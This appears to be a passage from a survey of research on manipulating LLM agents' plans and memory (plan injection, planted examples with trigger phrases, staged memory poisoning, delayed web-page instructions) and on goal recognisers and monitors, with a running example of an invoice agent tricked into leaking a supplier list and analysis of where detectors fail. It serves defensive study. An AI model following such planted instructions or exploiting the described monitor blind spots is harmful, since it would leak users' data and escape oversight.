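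More detailed records can also help, because discarding information never increases the KL divergence between honest and manipulated behaviour and often reduces it. For example, a monitor that sees an email's recipient and attachment can tell a payment confirmation from an email with the supplier list attached, which it could not do from the tool names alone.

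## Attacks on the plans of LLM agents, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have tested attacks on most of the channels through which LLM agents receive information. They usually name an attack after its channel, such as a web page or a memory file, but defenders also need to know which part of the planning problem the attack changes.

| What changes | Part of the planning problem | In the invoice example |
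|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal | The agent concludes that the user really wants to send out the supplier list |
| Order of steps | The preconditions of actions | The agent concludes that it must send the list before it can pay |
| Believed facts | The initial state, or what actions do | The agent believes that the single-supplier lookup is out of order |
| Role | The available actions and their costs | The agent takes on the role of an auditor who reports to an outside address |
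| Stored plan | The plan itself | The saved list of steps now includes sending the supplier list |
| Remembered examples | The planner | Past records show the agent sending the list whenever it pays a bill |

In the first four rows, the model still makes the plan, but from altered information. An attacker who edits a stored plan bypasses the model's planning. Planted examples change how the model plans, much as a false entry in a plan library would. The rows can overlap. For example, the lie about the bank is a false fact that also changes the order of the steps.

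### Four attacks on one planner

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested one attack for each of the first four rows. The target was a set of three agents running on the same model. A planner turned the user's goal and some context into a list of steps, and an executor carried them out with simulated tools. A critic then compared the plan and its results with the goal, and labelled the plan aligned, drifted or unsafe.

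The attacker could add one passage to the planner's context. Each passage looked like routine output from a tool:

- Goal substitution used a fake record of the user's preferences, which gave a different objective as the one the user had meant.
- Priority inversion used a fake compliance check that required the attacker's step to come first.
- Context pollution used false facts in the format of search results from the organisation's own knowledge base.
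- Role confusion used a fake settings update that gave the agent a new job and new constraints.

A keyword filter caught none of them, because the passages did not contain the stock phrases it looked for.

Wang argues that attacking the planner does more damage than hijacking a tool call, since a corrupted call affects one step and a corrupted plan can affect every step. This is true of an agent that settles its whole plan before acting. But in the basic loop that Costa and colleagues describe, the agent chooses its next step on every turn, so a planted tool result can also change every later step.

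The experiment covered nine models and four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan. It had 3,479 episodes, with about 56 for a typical combination of model and attack. Wang measured how far plans changed with a quantity called StepShift:

StepShift = edit distance between the normal and attacked plans / length of the longer plan

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of steps into the other.

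GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 0.68. The rates for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were close to zero, although their plans changed considerably. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored zero on both attack success and plan change. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, that a critic built on the same model as the planner has the same blind spots, and that reasoning protects a model against these attacks.

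### A success rate that depends on the critic

The first conclusion depends on an odd definition of success. An attack counts as successful if the critic labels the plan drifted or unsafe, so the "success rate" is the rate at which the critic flags attacked plans. A model whose critic caught every attack would score 1.00 and look completely vulnerable. Wang also reports a "stealth" rate, the share of attacked plans that the critic labels aligned, but this is just 1 minus the success rate.

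GPT-5's score of 0.68 may therefore reflect a better critic or only a stricter one. When there was no attack, its critic still flagged 52 percent of the travel plans and 17 percent of the financial plans, and its false alarm rate averaged about 18 percent over the four tasks.

StepShift does not depend on the critic, but it needs a baseline because a model may write a different plan each time it receives the same request. The table averages Wang's figures over the four attacks, and the last column subtracts the baseline, which is the StepShift of runs without an attack.

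| Model | "Success rate" | StepShift under attack | StepShift without attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For individual attacks, GPT-5's StepShift ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.45 to 0.77 for the two supposedly blind models. With the baseline subtracted, GPT-5's plans changed less than those of any other model in the table except DeepSeek-R1. The subtraction is rough because edit distances aren't additive, and a changed plan isn't necessarily harmful. But these figures don't support the claim that GPT-5 was the most vulnerable.

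Another result has the same problem. Wang reports that the success rate rises to 1.00 for every model when there is no critic, and infers that the critic provides real protection. But these runs have no verdicts to count, so the 1.00 follows from how Wang scores them. Elsewhere the paper reports a rate of only 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 in the same condition.

### Why the critics approved changed plans

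Wang explains the near-zero rates of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B by arguing that the planted passage biases both the planner and the critic, because they use the same model. By Wang's definition, however, the critic receives only the goal, the plan and the results, not the passage.

To show that the approved plans had departed from their goals, Wang had two other models score 200 episodes from 0 to 1. Plans made without an attack scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had called aligned averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B. Wang describes the judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, as independent of the attacked systems, but both are among the nine attacked models, and Llama-3.3-70B judged its own plans.

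That overlap undermines the explanation as well as the judges' independence. Wang reports that both judges gave the attacked plans lower scores, so Llama-3.3-70B, as a judge, detected problems in plans it had approved as a critic. When Wang prompted it to critique its own plans directly, it detected between 30 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the type, although the paper's text gives this figure as zero. The critic's instructions seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

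DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a measurement fault than resistance to the attack. Its StepShift was exactly 0.00 in every task, even between runs without an attack, while every other model showed some variation. The program would have produced the same result if it had failed to extract any steps from the model's output, because it would have been comparing two empty plans. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, found that a different attack worked on DeepSeek-R1.

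### Two detectors

Wang also proposes two ways to detect a corrupted plan. GoalAnchorCheck has the planner's own model rate how well each step fits the user's goal, from 0 to 1, and flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. CrossAgentConsensus gives the user's goal, without the planted passage, to a model from a different family, which generates a reference plan. It flags the original plan if the normalised edit distance between the two plans is above 0.4.

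| Model | GoalAnchorCheck | CrossAgentConsensus | Either detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84–95% | 89–97% | 96–100% |
| GPT-4o | 12–75% | 43–89% | 71–91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–23% | 80–100% | 80–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The ranges cover the four attacks. Wang gives no false alarm rate for either detector, and a detector that flagged every plan would score 100 percent. The last row suggests that this is a serious problem, because CrossAgentConsensus flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan even though, according to StepShift, the attacks had not changed any of them. Two models can write different plans for the same harmless request, and an edit distance counts those differences as evidence of an attack.

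Wang states that the two detectors together beat three simpler checks in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the detailed results show 11 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses. Four of the wins are on DeepSeek-R1, where there was nothing to detect.

Both detectors would also miss the attack on the invoice agent. In the five-step plan that pays the bill and then sends out the list, four steps serve the user's goal. Even if GoalAnchorCheck scored those steps 1 and the send call 0, the average would be 0.8, far above the threshold. A reference plan would have four steps: open, read, fetch one supplier, pay. The manipulated plan differs from it by one replacement and one insertion, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4, which does not exceed the 0.4 threshold. If the reference plan fetched all suppliers, the distance would be only 0.2. Checking for individual steps with no counterpart in the reference plan would work better,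 because the send call would stand out however many ordinary steps surrounded it.

Some of *PlanFlip*'s findings hold despite these problems. In eight of the nine models, plans changed more under attack than between ordinary runs, though part of that difference may come from adding any extra text, since the ordinary runs had no added passage. There is also reasonable evidence that a model's own critic can be too lenient, because DeepSeek-V3.1 gave lower scores to plans that GPT-4o's critic had approved.

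The experiment therefore gives some support for checking plans with a different model, but it combines two changes. The reference planner uses a different model, and it also never sees the planted passage. The second change alone keeps the passage from influencing the reference plan, and PlanGuard and similar defences also rely on a plan made from the user's request alone. The planner's own model would get the same benefit if it started from a clean context, but Wang did not test this. A different model could still help catch mistakes that the original model makes consistently, though ordinary differences in style would cause more false alarms.

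### Adding steps to a stored plan

In the attacks so far, the planner has a chance to reject the planted text. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, put the attacker's steps directly into the plan an agent has saved, which they call plan injection. They describe an agent's context as the user's prompt p, outside data d, fixed knowledge k, the interaction history h and the stored plan P. The attack changes only the last of these:

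(p, d, k, h, P) becomes (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ)

where δ is the inserted material.

Patlan and colleagues attacked two agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, both running mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use has a single controller that picks the next action from the user's goal and the record of what it has done. It has no separate plan, so they altered its stored memory instead. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into steps and passes them to a second agent. After every step, the planner compares progress with the plan and revises the plan if necessary, which gives it a chance to notice a step that doesn't belong.

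The inserted steps fitted the user's task to three degrees:

1. A non-contextual injection has nothing to do with the task, such as a step that sends out the user's address during a search for recipes.
2. A task-aligned injection concerns the same subject as the task.
3. A context-chained injection adds intermediate steps, so that each one seems to follow from the step before it and the last achieves the attacker's aim.

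For the invoice agent, a chain might begin by checking the supplier against the full list and continue by having an outside service verify that list. Each step before the last has an innocent explanation, so the last deceptive point comes just before the leak.

The first set of tests, all on Agent-E, used 15 examples of each of four aims, with five runs per example. Getting the agent to express a chosen opinion was easiest, working 70.7 percent of the time without any link to the task and 94.7 percent with one. Getting it to give a wrong factual answer never worked without a link and worked 18.7 percent of the time with one. Stealing private data also never worked without a link, but it worked in 35.6 percent of task-aligned attempts and 53.3 percent of chained ones. The planner could check factual answers against what it found on the web but had little to check opinions against.

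Patlan and colleagues compared plan injection with prompt injection on a second set of 45 web tasks, again targeting private data. A language model adapted each injection to what the agent had done so far. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then added safety guidelines to the agents' standing instructions and marked all retrieved web content as data. Prompt injection became much less effective, but chained injections into memory or the plan still succeeded 63 percent of the time on Browser-use and 46 percent on Agent-E.

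| Injection, with defences on | Browser-use | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 31% | 20.6% |
| Context-chained | 63% | 46% |

Patlan and colleagues report that plan injection is up to three times as effective as comparable prompt attacks. This advantage exists only when defences are on, and those defences protect web content rather than the stored plan. The comparison therefore shows that protecting web content leaves the stored plan exposed, but not that plan injection is inherently three times as powerful.

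The attacker also needs more access, since someone who sends a fake invoice cannot normally write to the agent's saved plan. Patlan and colleagues still call their setting restricted because the attacker cannot alter the user's instruction, the web pages or the agent's code. They say an attacker could gain access through unencrypted files on the user's computer, external cloud storage or compromised browser extensions. They also mention that a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek exposed chat records and access keys. Where such access is a risk, the firm could store a cryptographic signature with each plan so that the agent can detect edits by anyone without the key. The signature would not help if the planner itself wrote the bad step after reading planted text.

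### From backdoored examples to poisoned memory

Many agents receive worked examples, either in their standing instructions or from a memory of earlier tasks. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents running on 13 models, includes an early attack on such examples, called a "plan-of-thought backdoor". The attacker, perhaps posing as a prompt-writing expert, supplies example plans for the agent's standing instructions. In some of these examples, the request contains a trigger phrase and the plan includes an extra step that uses the attacker's tool. When a new request contains the phrase, the model may copy the extra step.

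The backdoor worked 42 percent of the time on average, with rates of 100 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A few examples were enough to make some models plan badly, without any retraining. However, the attacker had to insert the trigger into the user's request, so this attack is not plan manipulation in the strict sense. In the same tests, poisoning the agents' memory without knowing how the memory worked internally succeeded only 8 percent of the time.

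Dong and colleagues got much better results by attacking memory with a method called MINJA, which requires only an ordinary user's access. Their agents saved past requests together with the reasoning used to answer them. For each new request, the agent retrieved the three to five most similar records and used them as examples. The attack depends on several people sharing one memory, so that the attacker's records can influence someone else's task.

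The attacker picks a victim term, such as one patient's identity number, and a target term, such as another patient's. The aim is for the agent to answer questions about the first patient with data about the second. A normal request about the first patient would never produce a record like that, so the attacker builds one in stages:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the data is now under the second patient's number.
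2. The agent accepts the explanation and begins its reasoning with a linking step from the first patient to the second. It saves the request and the reasoning.
3. The attacker sends similar requests with a little less of the explanation each time. The agent now retrieves its own earlier records and repeats the linking step.
4. Eventually the request looks entirely normal, but the saved reasoning still contains the link.

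When a real user later asks about the first patient, the agent finds these normal-looking records and copies their reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested an online shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, with nine pairs of terms in each setting. On average, 98.2 percent of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8 percent of later requests containing the victim term led to the malicious reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57 percent on one set of medical records to 99 percent for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

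A large number of harmless records in a shared memory is not a reliable defence, because they weakened the attack only in some tests. On the set of medical records where the attack was weakest, its success rate fell from 69 to 31 percent as the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100. On another set of medical records and in the shopping tests, the rate stayed above 80 percent throughout.

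Asking GPT-4o to screen the requests did not work reliably either. When given a prompt describing this exact trick, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on one set of medical records but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. When asked to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the first set of medical records.

An attacker could use this method against the invoice agent to link one supplier to another supplier's bank account. The agent would still open the mailbox, read the invoice, look up one supplier and pay. A recogniser that checks only which tools the agent calls would find no evidence of an attack, because the sequence is an optimal plan for the user's goal. It would need to compare the account number with a trusted record. Giving each user a separate memory would stop other users from planting malicious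 records, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over a user's account.

### Poisoning memory through a web page

An attacker may not need an account. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save a full record of what they see while browsing. The attacker plants an instruction in a product page or forum post, which the agent views and saves during one task. During a later task on another website, the agent retrieves that record because it covers a similar subject, and may then carry out the instruction.

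The delay defeats a common safeguard that limits an agent to the website its current task requires. The planted instruction tells the agent to act only once it reaches the attacker's chosen site, which it will visit later with full permission. In tests of four models, the agents acted on the instruction during the first task in fewer than 1 percent of runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

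Zou and colleagues paired about 280 earlier and later tasks on simulated shopping, discussion and classified-ad sites. They tried a plain command, a message that looked like an urgent system notice, and an instruction that applied only if the agent was struggling. They tested the conditional instruction on working websites and on unreliable ones, where a program dropped 40 percent of clicks, reversed scrolling and scrambled typed text.

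| Model | Plain command | System notice | If struggling, working site | If struggling, unreliable site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that agents in difficulty are more susceptible to manipulation, but the result also has a simpler explanation. The planted instruction applied only to an agent that was struggling, so an agent that followed it literally would also have obeyed far more often on the unreliable site. Agents could also take up to 37 steps on that site instead of 15, which gave them more opportunities to obey. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the plain command on the unreliable site as well.

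The rates also apply only when the poisoned record reaches the agent. Zou and colleagues inserted the malicious text into recorded tasks themselves and matched each one with a later task on a related subject. In ordinary use, an agent might never retrieve the record. But one record can influence many later tasks, so a modest success rate per task could still add up to many successful attacks.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) examines memory poisoning more broadly, identifying four channels through which attackers can get material into an agent's memory and grouping the attacks into six classes. Agents that save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. One likely reason is that such defences focus on text as it arrives from outside, and by the time the agent retrieves that text from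 memory, it may look like part of the agent's own experience. Labelling each record with its source would let the agent treat a remembered web page as cautiously as a new one.

### When the request itself is the attack

All these attacks assume an honest user, but *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) does not. In this attack, an employee submits a routine-sounding request that breaks company policy when carried out, and the agent divides it into steps that each look harmless. For instance, an employee asks for live customer figures that board members can view on their own devices. The agent extracts the records, reformats them and publishes them to an outside service without the approval the firm requires for sharing personal data.

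This is not plan manipulation, because the context is clean and the plan faithfully serves the user's instruction. It is a useful boundary case because the defender faces a similar problem of judging a sequence of permitted actions. Comparing the plan with the request would reveal nothing wrong, so the defender has to compare it with the firm's policy.

Ahad and colleagues had a small open-weight OpenAI model turn each of 14 requests into a three-step plan. Two safety classifiers decided whether a plan could proceed, and neither flagged any of the requests or the 42 steps. Ten of the 14 plans counted as successful attacks. A "compositional intent verifier", a language model that judges the whole plan, detected all ten.

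This perfect detection rate is circular because Ahad and colleagues counted a plan as an attack only if the verifier had already called it unsafe. The verifier was uncertain about the other four plans, which a different judge had also rated as serious violations. A set of fixed rules gave a more informative result because it played no part in deciding what counted as an attack. The rules follow data through the plan and check, for example, whether personal records go to an outside address. They flagged nine of the ten plans and none of eight harmless ones.

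Ahad and colleagues also claim to prove that no improvement to a classifier that checks one step at a time could solve the problem. Their proof assumes that every step is safe by itself, but when they asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it reported a violation in all 14 plans. Sending customer records to an outside service, for example, can look suspicious even without knowing the earlier steps. Better checks of single steps might therefore have caught many of these cases, though judging the whole plan is still sensible because some violations depend on a combination of steps.

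### Injection rates in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since made prompt injection much harder. In the 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, instructions planted in tool results hijacked GPT-4o 62 percent of the time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July 2026, describes large gains in resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing. The figures below for Opus 5 and related models are from the card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Those for GPT-5.6 are from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's system card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

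| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.77% |
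| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 2.94% |

The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show whose models are safer. Resistance to indirect injection improved further after the summer, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those models.

These figures also weaken Wang's claim that capability makes models more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that attack success rose as models became better at following instructions, then fell as the strongest models refused more often. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and resists injection better. Vulnerability evidently depends on training and safeguards, not just general ability.

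Attack success rates can differ widely between settings even when the average is low. VentureBeat (2026) reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

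Someone who sends fake invoices can usually try more than once. GPT-5.6 Sol's average attack success rate was 3.77 percent per attempt. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 54 percent chance that at least one of 20 would succeed. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts are not independent. At 17.8 percent per attempt, 200 independent attempts on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have included a success, so some situations must have resisted every attempt. Anthropic accounts for persistence in its own browser tests by using an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques.

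The success rates from 2024 and 2025 for text planted in tool results are therefore a poor guide to the newest models. The results on stored plans and memory may be less outdated, since these injection tests do not cover those channels. Poisoned memories still misled GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model that Zou and colleagues tested, in up to 23 percent of tasks. Patlan and colleagues mention early signs that stronger reasoning models resist plan injection better, but they did not test this systematically.

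The system-card tests also don't cover false facts. They measure whether a model carries out instructions planted by an attacker, and the lie about the bank contains no instructions.

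## Inferring the goals of LLM agents from their actions, 2025 and 2026

Among the recognisers from planning research, cost-difference methods assume that the observed agent prefers low-cost plans, and landmark methods assume that it does everything its goal requires. Since 2025, researchers have measured how LLM agents plan and act, mostly to find out how capable or reliable they are. A defender can use these measurements to judge whether a recogniser would work on LLM agents.

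### How cheap the plans are

LLMs used to fail at simple planning problems, but the strongest now find valid plans about as often as specialised planning programs. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and checked every solution with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner in the test solved 234.

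A valid plan can still waste steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking problems with a known optimal cost. The paper reports that the model's successful plans stay at that cost, but this seems inconsistent with the paper's own counts. On one set of problems, the model solved about 58 percent but found an optimal plan for only 21 percent, so most of its valid plans were not optimal. When the blocks it needed were stacked in the same towers, which made its goals interfere with one another, the share solved optimally fell to 10 percent, and its valid plans cost about 25 to 35 percent more than necessary.

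*CostBench* (2025) tests whether agents that call tools, as office agents do, find the cheapest sequence of calls. Most models completed the tasks, but on those that needed five calls, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the cheapest sequence more than 60 percent of the time. On tasks that needed eight calls, even GPT-5 matched it less than 75 percent of the time.

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, which allows no wasted steps, would often rule out the true goal of an agent like this. Their 2010 method handles wasted steps better. A step that serves none of the candidate goals lengthens the plans for all of them by the same amount, so it has little effect on their ranking. But a wasted step that happens to serve a rival goal, such as an unnecessary bulk fetch, can distort the ranking.

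A defender could also use records of honest runs to set β, the constant for how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Under the 2010 formula, an agent takes an action that makes its plan one step longer with probability 1 / (1 + e^β). If honest agents do this in a share w of runs, then

β = ln((1 − w) / w)

The table applies this to the five-action plan that pays the invoice and then sends out the supplier list. As before, the combined goal has a prior probability of 5 percent, and payment alone has 95 percent.

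| Honest runs with the extra call | β | Probability of the combined goal after the send call |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.0 | 9% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 34% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 96% |

The formula uses one β for every kind of waste, although an honest agent might often read an email twice and almost never send out a supplier list. Counting how often honest agents make each particular call would give the recogniser much stronger evidence.

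Landmark methods don't penalise unnecessary actions, because an agent that takes a detour still passes every landmark on the way to its goal. But an unnecessary call can also achieve a landmark for a rival goal, as the bulk fetch does for the attacker's goal.

### Running the same task twice

LLM agents also vary from one run to the next. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

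Yagubyan scored how similar the order of tool calls was in each pair of runs, using 1 minus the normalised edit distance. A score of 1 means the two runs called the same tools in the same order. The average was 0.87, with models ranging from 0.71 to 0.92. The average fell to 0.79 on deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

An attack might cause about that much variation. The five-action invoice plan scores 0.8 against an honest run that fetches all suppliers, so a monitor that measured only a run's distance from a typical one could not distinguish this attack from ordinary variation on a vague request.

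The arguments of the calls, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with an average agreement of 0.69. Yagubyan calls this variation benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. That conclusion doesn't apply to security, where an attacker might need to change only the account number in an otherwise normal payment.

Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two calls, because 60 percent of the differences between runs began in those calls. On the invoice task, this would not detect manipulation, since honest and manipulated agents both begin by opening the mailbox and reading the invoice.

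*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found similar variation in newer models over 8,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences per task, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on tasks where they produced at most two sequences, and 41 to 65 percent where they produced four or more. On hard tasks, however, 52 of the 61 consistent results were wrong. Consistency is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent misled by a planted sentence may be misled every time.

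Variation of this kind is a bigger problem for plan libraries than for landmarks. Goldman and colleagues' model needs a probability for every choice the agent makes, and the usual assumption that all choices are equally likely has no basis in how LLMs behave. Landmark counting mostly ignores the order of the calls.

### Whether agents follow the plans they state

If agents declared their plans and kept to them, a monitor could read the plan instead of inferring it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary step-by-step loop running on the model that wrote it. A rule-based checker passed a run if it contained all the declared steps in the declared order, with any number of other actions in between.

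Between 12 and 68 percent of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Runs with long plans passed least often. On one set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39 percent of its plans with four or five steps, but 6 percent of those with more than ten. When the surrounding program enforced the declared structure, success on simulated household tasks rose from 48 to 92 percent. Some of that gain may instead come from trying several plans and keeping the most promising result, as the structure that worked best on those tasks does.

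As a security check, this test would fail many honest agents for skipping or reordering steps. Because the checker allows extra actions, it would also pass the invoice agent if the agent declared an ordinary payment plan, carried it out and then sent the supplier list.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use a measure that does count extra steps. They studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standing instructions told it to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Their score combines three fractions:

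compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that first appeared in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases planned or performed.

An agent that carries out a four-phase plan and adds a fifth phase has a coverage of 1, an order score of 1 and a fidelity of 4/5, which gives a compliance score of 0.93. An agent that skips one of the four phases has a coverage of 0.75, an order score of 0.75 and a fidelity of 1, which gives 0.83. The invoice agent that leaks the list after paying therefore gets a higher compliance score than a coding agent that fixes a bug without first reproducing it. The measure suits its original purpose of explaining why agents fail to fix bugs, but a monitor would need to check fidelity separately.

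Liu and colleagues found that honest deviations often follow a pattern. For example, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase, and agents without a plan fell back on routines from their training. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. A defender who knew a model's habits could discount them, much as Kasumba and colleagues replaced the assumption of optimal behaviour with a model trained on people's recorded moves.

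### Objects that look like goals

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how consistently an LLM agent pursues its goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on grids shown as text. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on 7 × 7 grids to 79 percent on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

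When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key 67 percent of the time. The main results do not show how often it took that route without a key there, so it is uncertain how much the key affected its choice.

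A recogniser that listed "get the key" as a candidate goal would find evidence for it in these runs, although nobody gave the agent that goal. Tools could mislead a recogniser in the same way. The earlier 9.5 percent probability of the attacker's goal after a bulk fetch assumed that honest agents make that call half the time. If the bulk tool attracted honest agents as strongly as the key did, so that they chose it 67 percent of the time, the probability would be 7.3 percent.

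Some of the agent's errors may have come from a faulty internal map of the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct this map from the model's internal activity. Averaged over grid sizes, 58 percent of the agent's non-optimal moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

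Even so, the approach suits an agent that has been lied to. A recogniser that could read the agent's false belief about the bank would identify the real problem instead of inferring a hostile goal. The method is still far from being able to do this. It has been tried only on small grids, and altering the activity in a single layer did not change the agent's moves, so the probe shows that the model contains the information but not that the model uses it to choose a move.

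Similar goals are hard for recognisers to tell apart, and they also seem to make hijacking easier. In *Hidden in Memory*, a 2026 study of poisoned agent memories, agents acted on a planted goal in 546 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 78.8 percent when the planted goal was close in meaning to the user's task and 12.2 percent when it was not. Tasks that are close in meaning often start with the same steps, so the most successful attacks may also take the longest to show in the agent's actions.

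### Language models as recognisers

An LLM can also act as the goal recogniser. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLMs with the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues on four planning domains. Each LLM received the action model, the initial state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. Without examples or extra training, it had to assign each goal a probability and return the most probable goal or goals.

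A recogniser counted as correct if the true goal was among those it returned. A recogniser that returned the whole list would always be correct, so Gusmão and colleagues also report precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. The table gives accuracy in percent, with precision in brackets.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
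| Landmark method | 44.8 (39.4) | 69.0 (63.7) | 98.8 (89.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 (27.6) | 76.7 (54.3) | 96.9 (94.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 (14.9) | 45.5 (32.1) | 78.5 (66.3) |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 (16.4) | 36.4 (22.6) | 44.8 (32.1) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 (3.0) | 6.8 (6.3) | 24.5 (23.9) |

With 10 percent of the actions visible, GPT-OSS returned 4.9 goals on average from about 14.5 candidates per problem, while the landmark method returned 1.3. Picking 4.9 candidates at random would include the true goal about a third of the time, compared with 9 percent for 1.3, so GPT-OSS had an advantage in the comparison it seems to win easily. The landmark method has higher precision until all the actions are visible.

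GPT-4o hardly improved as it saw more of the plan, which suggests that it relied on general knowledge of the goals agents tend to have in such domains. GPT-5.4 still missed the true goal in more than a fifth of problems when it saw every action, even though tracing those actions would have shown which goal they achieved. In one case it got the final stack of blocks wrong. But GPT-5.4 wrote only about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-OSS wrote between 6,800 and 11,200, so the gap between them may have more to do with how long each model worked on a problem than with its ability. The required answer format also put the probabilities before the explanation.

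The prompt didn't tell the models that actions might be missing from the record. Some treated a gap as an error, and Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible and gave no answer. A monitor inside the agent's own program wouldn't have this problem because it receives every call. But early in a plan it would have only the first actions to work from, while the 10 percent in these tests was a random sample that could include late and revealing actions.

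The landmark method was also faster. It took about three seconds per problem, while GPT-4o took 9 to 11 and GPT-5.4 took 15 to 17. Those delays might be acceptable before a payment but not before every call.

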